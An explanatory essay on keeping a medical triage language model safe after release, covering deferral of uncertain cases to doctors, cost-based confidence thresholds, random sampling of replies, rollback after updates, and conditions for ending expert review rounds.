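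On this evidence, developers should expect corrections to become less frequent but never stop, and should keep some money for them. Language models are also harder to correct safely than rules. Retraining a model on the case of the child without a spleen can change its advice on any other case, and developers can't rule this out in advance. They could instead add exceptions that override the model's answers. *Paul Compton's home page* lists work in which ripple-down rules override another system's errors, including those of a machine-learned model. But an exception for missing spleens works only if the parent mentions it, either unprompted or in answer to a question from the model.

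### Passing uncertain cases to a doctor

If failures keep turning up, the developers can't wait for them to stop before releasing the model. They can let it answer the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a doctor, which is called deferral. Laboratories that use ripple-down rules already do this. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that over 80% of patient-specific reports from one company's customers go out without a person checking them.

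The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The model or a separate program scores each answer, and the model answers alone only if the score is high enough. Suppose 10,000 parents write each day, and the model would give 400 wrong answers (4%) if it handled every case alone. If the 1,000 cases with the lowest scores go to doctors and the model is wrong on 1% of the other 9,000, it still gives 90 wrong answers a day. The doctors have a chance to prevent the other 310. At five minutes a case, their work takes 83 hours and costs about $8,750 a day.

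The doctors won't prevent all 310 errors. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) simulated this kind of workflow and treats its result as an upper bound, because the simulation assumed that people get every deferred case right, although many are ambiguous. If doctors misjudge 10% of the 1,000 cases, they make 100 errors a day, and the total is 190.

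The benefit of deferring more cases soon shrinks. If the doctors take 2,000 cases a day and the error rate on the remaining 8,000 falls to 0.8%, the model gives 64 wrong answers a day. The extra 1,000 reviews therefore prevent at most 26 errors.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

All 90 of the errors that get through have high confidence scores, because the model answers only when its score is high. Like uncertainty sampling, a confidence threshold misses the vomiting, thirsty teenager. The model can be just as confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case, such as a feverish child without a spleen.

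*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to medical exam questions all agree but are wrong. The small model Qwen3-8B answered each question eight times, and if the answers differed, the system looked up medical documents and tried again. On MedQA, all eight initial answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Unanimous agreement, which developers might reasonably trust, was therefore a much weaker sign of a correct answer on the harder questions.

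Wang and colleagues looked for other signs of error in these unanimous answers by checking whether the eight explanations supported each other. They also had the system search for evidence against its answer, then answer eight more times with that evidence in view. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, so most wrong answers remained. It also changed in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where the original was right. On MedQA, merely telling the model to challenge its answer changed no majority answers, so the changes came from the evidence.

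The combined score let the system answer about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0%. At those rates, the system would answer about 413 of all 746 questions, getting 37 wrong, and withhold answers to the other 333, of which 63 would have been wrong and 270 right. A doctor would therefore review about four correct answers for every error caught. That may be acceptable in medicine, but a 9.0% error rate is still far too high for a system that answers patients without a doctor's review. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so larger models giving written advice could do better or worse.

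Telling the model to admit when it doesn't know is not a reliable substitute. *CLEAR* (2026) found that the wording of the "don't know" option changed how often medical models chose it, and that larger models weren't reliably better. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B declined to answer 22.2% of questions with no examples in its prompt and 1.3% with a few. Proxy graders have a similar problem. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) let graders decline to mark an answer. Physicians declined more often on questions they found harder, but seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time.

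Developers can also test whether a case is unfamiliar instead of relying on the model's confidence. Compton and colleagues' system issued a warning whenever a case had a value outside the range seen in earlier cases that followed the same sequence of rules. In the thyroid simulation, it flagged 92% of the errors, and an expert would have had to check only 17% to 18% of cases. Nearly all the errors it missed involved several results that were each slightly abnormal. This check would therefore also miss the sleepy baby who is breathing slightly fast and feeding slightly less. It would also be harder to apply to free text, where nearly every message is new in some way.

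### Setting the threshold by the harm

How confident does the model need to be before it answers alone? That depends on what a mistake would cost. If the doctor would get the case right, deferral is worth paying for when

chance that the model is wrong > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error.

A five-minute review costs $8.75. If the only likely error is an unnecessary appointment costing $200, the model should defer to a person when its chance of being wrong is above about 4.4%. If the error could be a missed emergency, and the developers value that harm at $500,000, it should defer when the chance is above one in 57,000. No confidence score is accurate enough to show that the chance is below that threshold, so it is safer to send every possible emergency to a person, whatever the score. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* recommends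 human review for cases the model labels urgent or emergency. But that rule depends on the model choosing one of those labels, so it wouldn't catch the teenager. For him, the developers need a separate check for danger signs such as vomiting with extreme thirst.

The penalties chosen for different errors can change which model looks best. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) compared three language models on triage in Nigerian primary care. When the penalties focused on emergencies, a rule that referred every patient immediately did better than all three models. Llama 3.1 8B came first when the penalties focused on keeping the health system sustainable, and Llama 3.3 70B came first when they were balanced. Developers should therefore agree on the penalties before seeing the results, or they may pick ones that favour their model.

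Once they have set a maximum error rate, they can test a threshold on cases that doctors have graded. Wang and colleagues' method calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were at the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1%, and 1,000 graded cases score above the threshold. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of four errors or fewer would be about 3%, so a team that finds four can accept the threshold with 95% confidence. Five errors are too many, because the chance of five or fewer would be about 7%. A team that tries ten thresholds is more likely to accept a bad one by chance, so it needs a stricter test for each. With the standard correction, it could accept at most two errors per threshold.

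This guarantee applies only if future cases resemble the graded ones. When Wang and colleagues pooled two sets of exam questions with different error rates, they couldn't certify any threshold. A triage team would need separate thresholds for cases as different as rashes and chest pain, and would have to retest them when the mix of cases changes, such as during flu season.

### What continues after release

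Deferred cases provide a steady supply of expert grades, but only on cases the model was unsure about. To learn about the others, doctors need to grade a random sample of the replies that patients received without review. At 100 a day, they would grade about 3,000 in a month. If 1% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. If the error rate doubled, a week's sample would contain about 14 errors instead of seven, which is enough to start an investigation. The sample does little to protect patients directly, because it would catch only about one of the 90 errors each day, possibly after the parent had acted on the advice.

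Complaints are useful because they can come from any of the 9,000 cases, including kinds too rare to appear in the sample. A doctor should review any complaint about serious harm the same day. But developers can't use the number of complaints as an error rate, since it may rise just because the company has made the complaint form easier to find.

When a doctor confirms a failure, the developers should first find out whether the model, the rubric or the deferral rule caused it. If the model answered a case it should have deferred, changing the deferral threshold may be enough. If the model needs retraining, they can write several versions of the case, train on some and test on the others, so that the model can't pass just by memorising the case.

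The stored cases work like those in PEIRS, except that with a language model the developers have to test after each update whether the old answers still hold. They should run each case several times and include reworded copies, since *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models change their triage advice when patients' wording varies in ways that don't matter clinically. They also need to retest the confidence threshold after each update, because a 95% score from the new model may not mean what it did before. If an important old failure has come back, the developers can keep using the previous version while they fix the new one.

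### Conditions for stopping

The developers can stop the regular rounds for one kind of case and continue them for another. How much evidence they need before stopping depends on how much harm an error could do. The limits below are examples, and doctors and patients should help set the actual ones. The third column uses the rule of three.

| Worst likely result of an error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Random cases needed with no failures |
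|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary appointment | 5% | 60 |
| Treatment a day or two late, with full recovery | 1% | 300 |
| Death or permanent injury | 0.1% | 3,000 |

For each kind of case, it is reasonable to stop the regular rounds and let the model answer alone when all of these conditions hold:

1. **The failure rate is within the limit.** Doctors have graded new random cases of this kind, and the upper end of the estimate is below the limit, not just the average. Where doctors themselves often misjudge the case, the grades come from later scans or other reliable results.
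2. **Dangerous slices pass separately.** A good result on ordinary fevers doesn't make up for a poor one on feverish babies.
3. **A fresh team finds little.** With as many hours as an earlier round, it finds at most one or two new types of failure. If any of them could kill a patient, the rounds continue.
4. **The last update did no serious damage.** The experts' own scores have held up along with the proxy grader's, and no dangerous failure has returned in the stored cases.
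5. **Deferral works in practice.** The developers have tested the threshold on the current model and the current mix of cases, and there are enough doctors to answer the deferred cases in time.
6. **Someone can withdraw the model.** Doctors review a random sample of replies, and a named person has the authority to restore the previous version if failures exceed a limit set before release.
7. **People keep the cases that fall short.** If the developers can't collect 3,000 suitable cases of a possibly fatal condition, a doctor reads every reply about it before the patient does.
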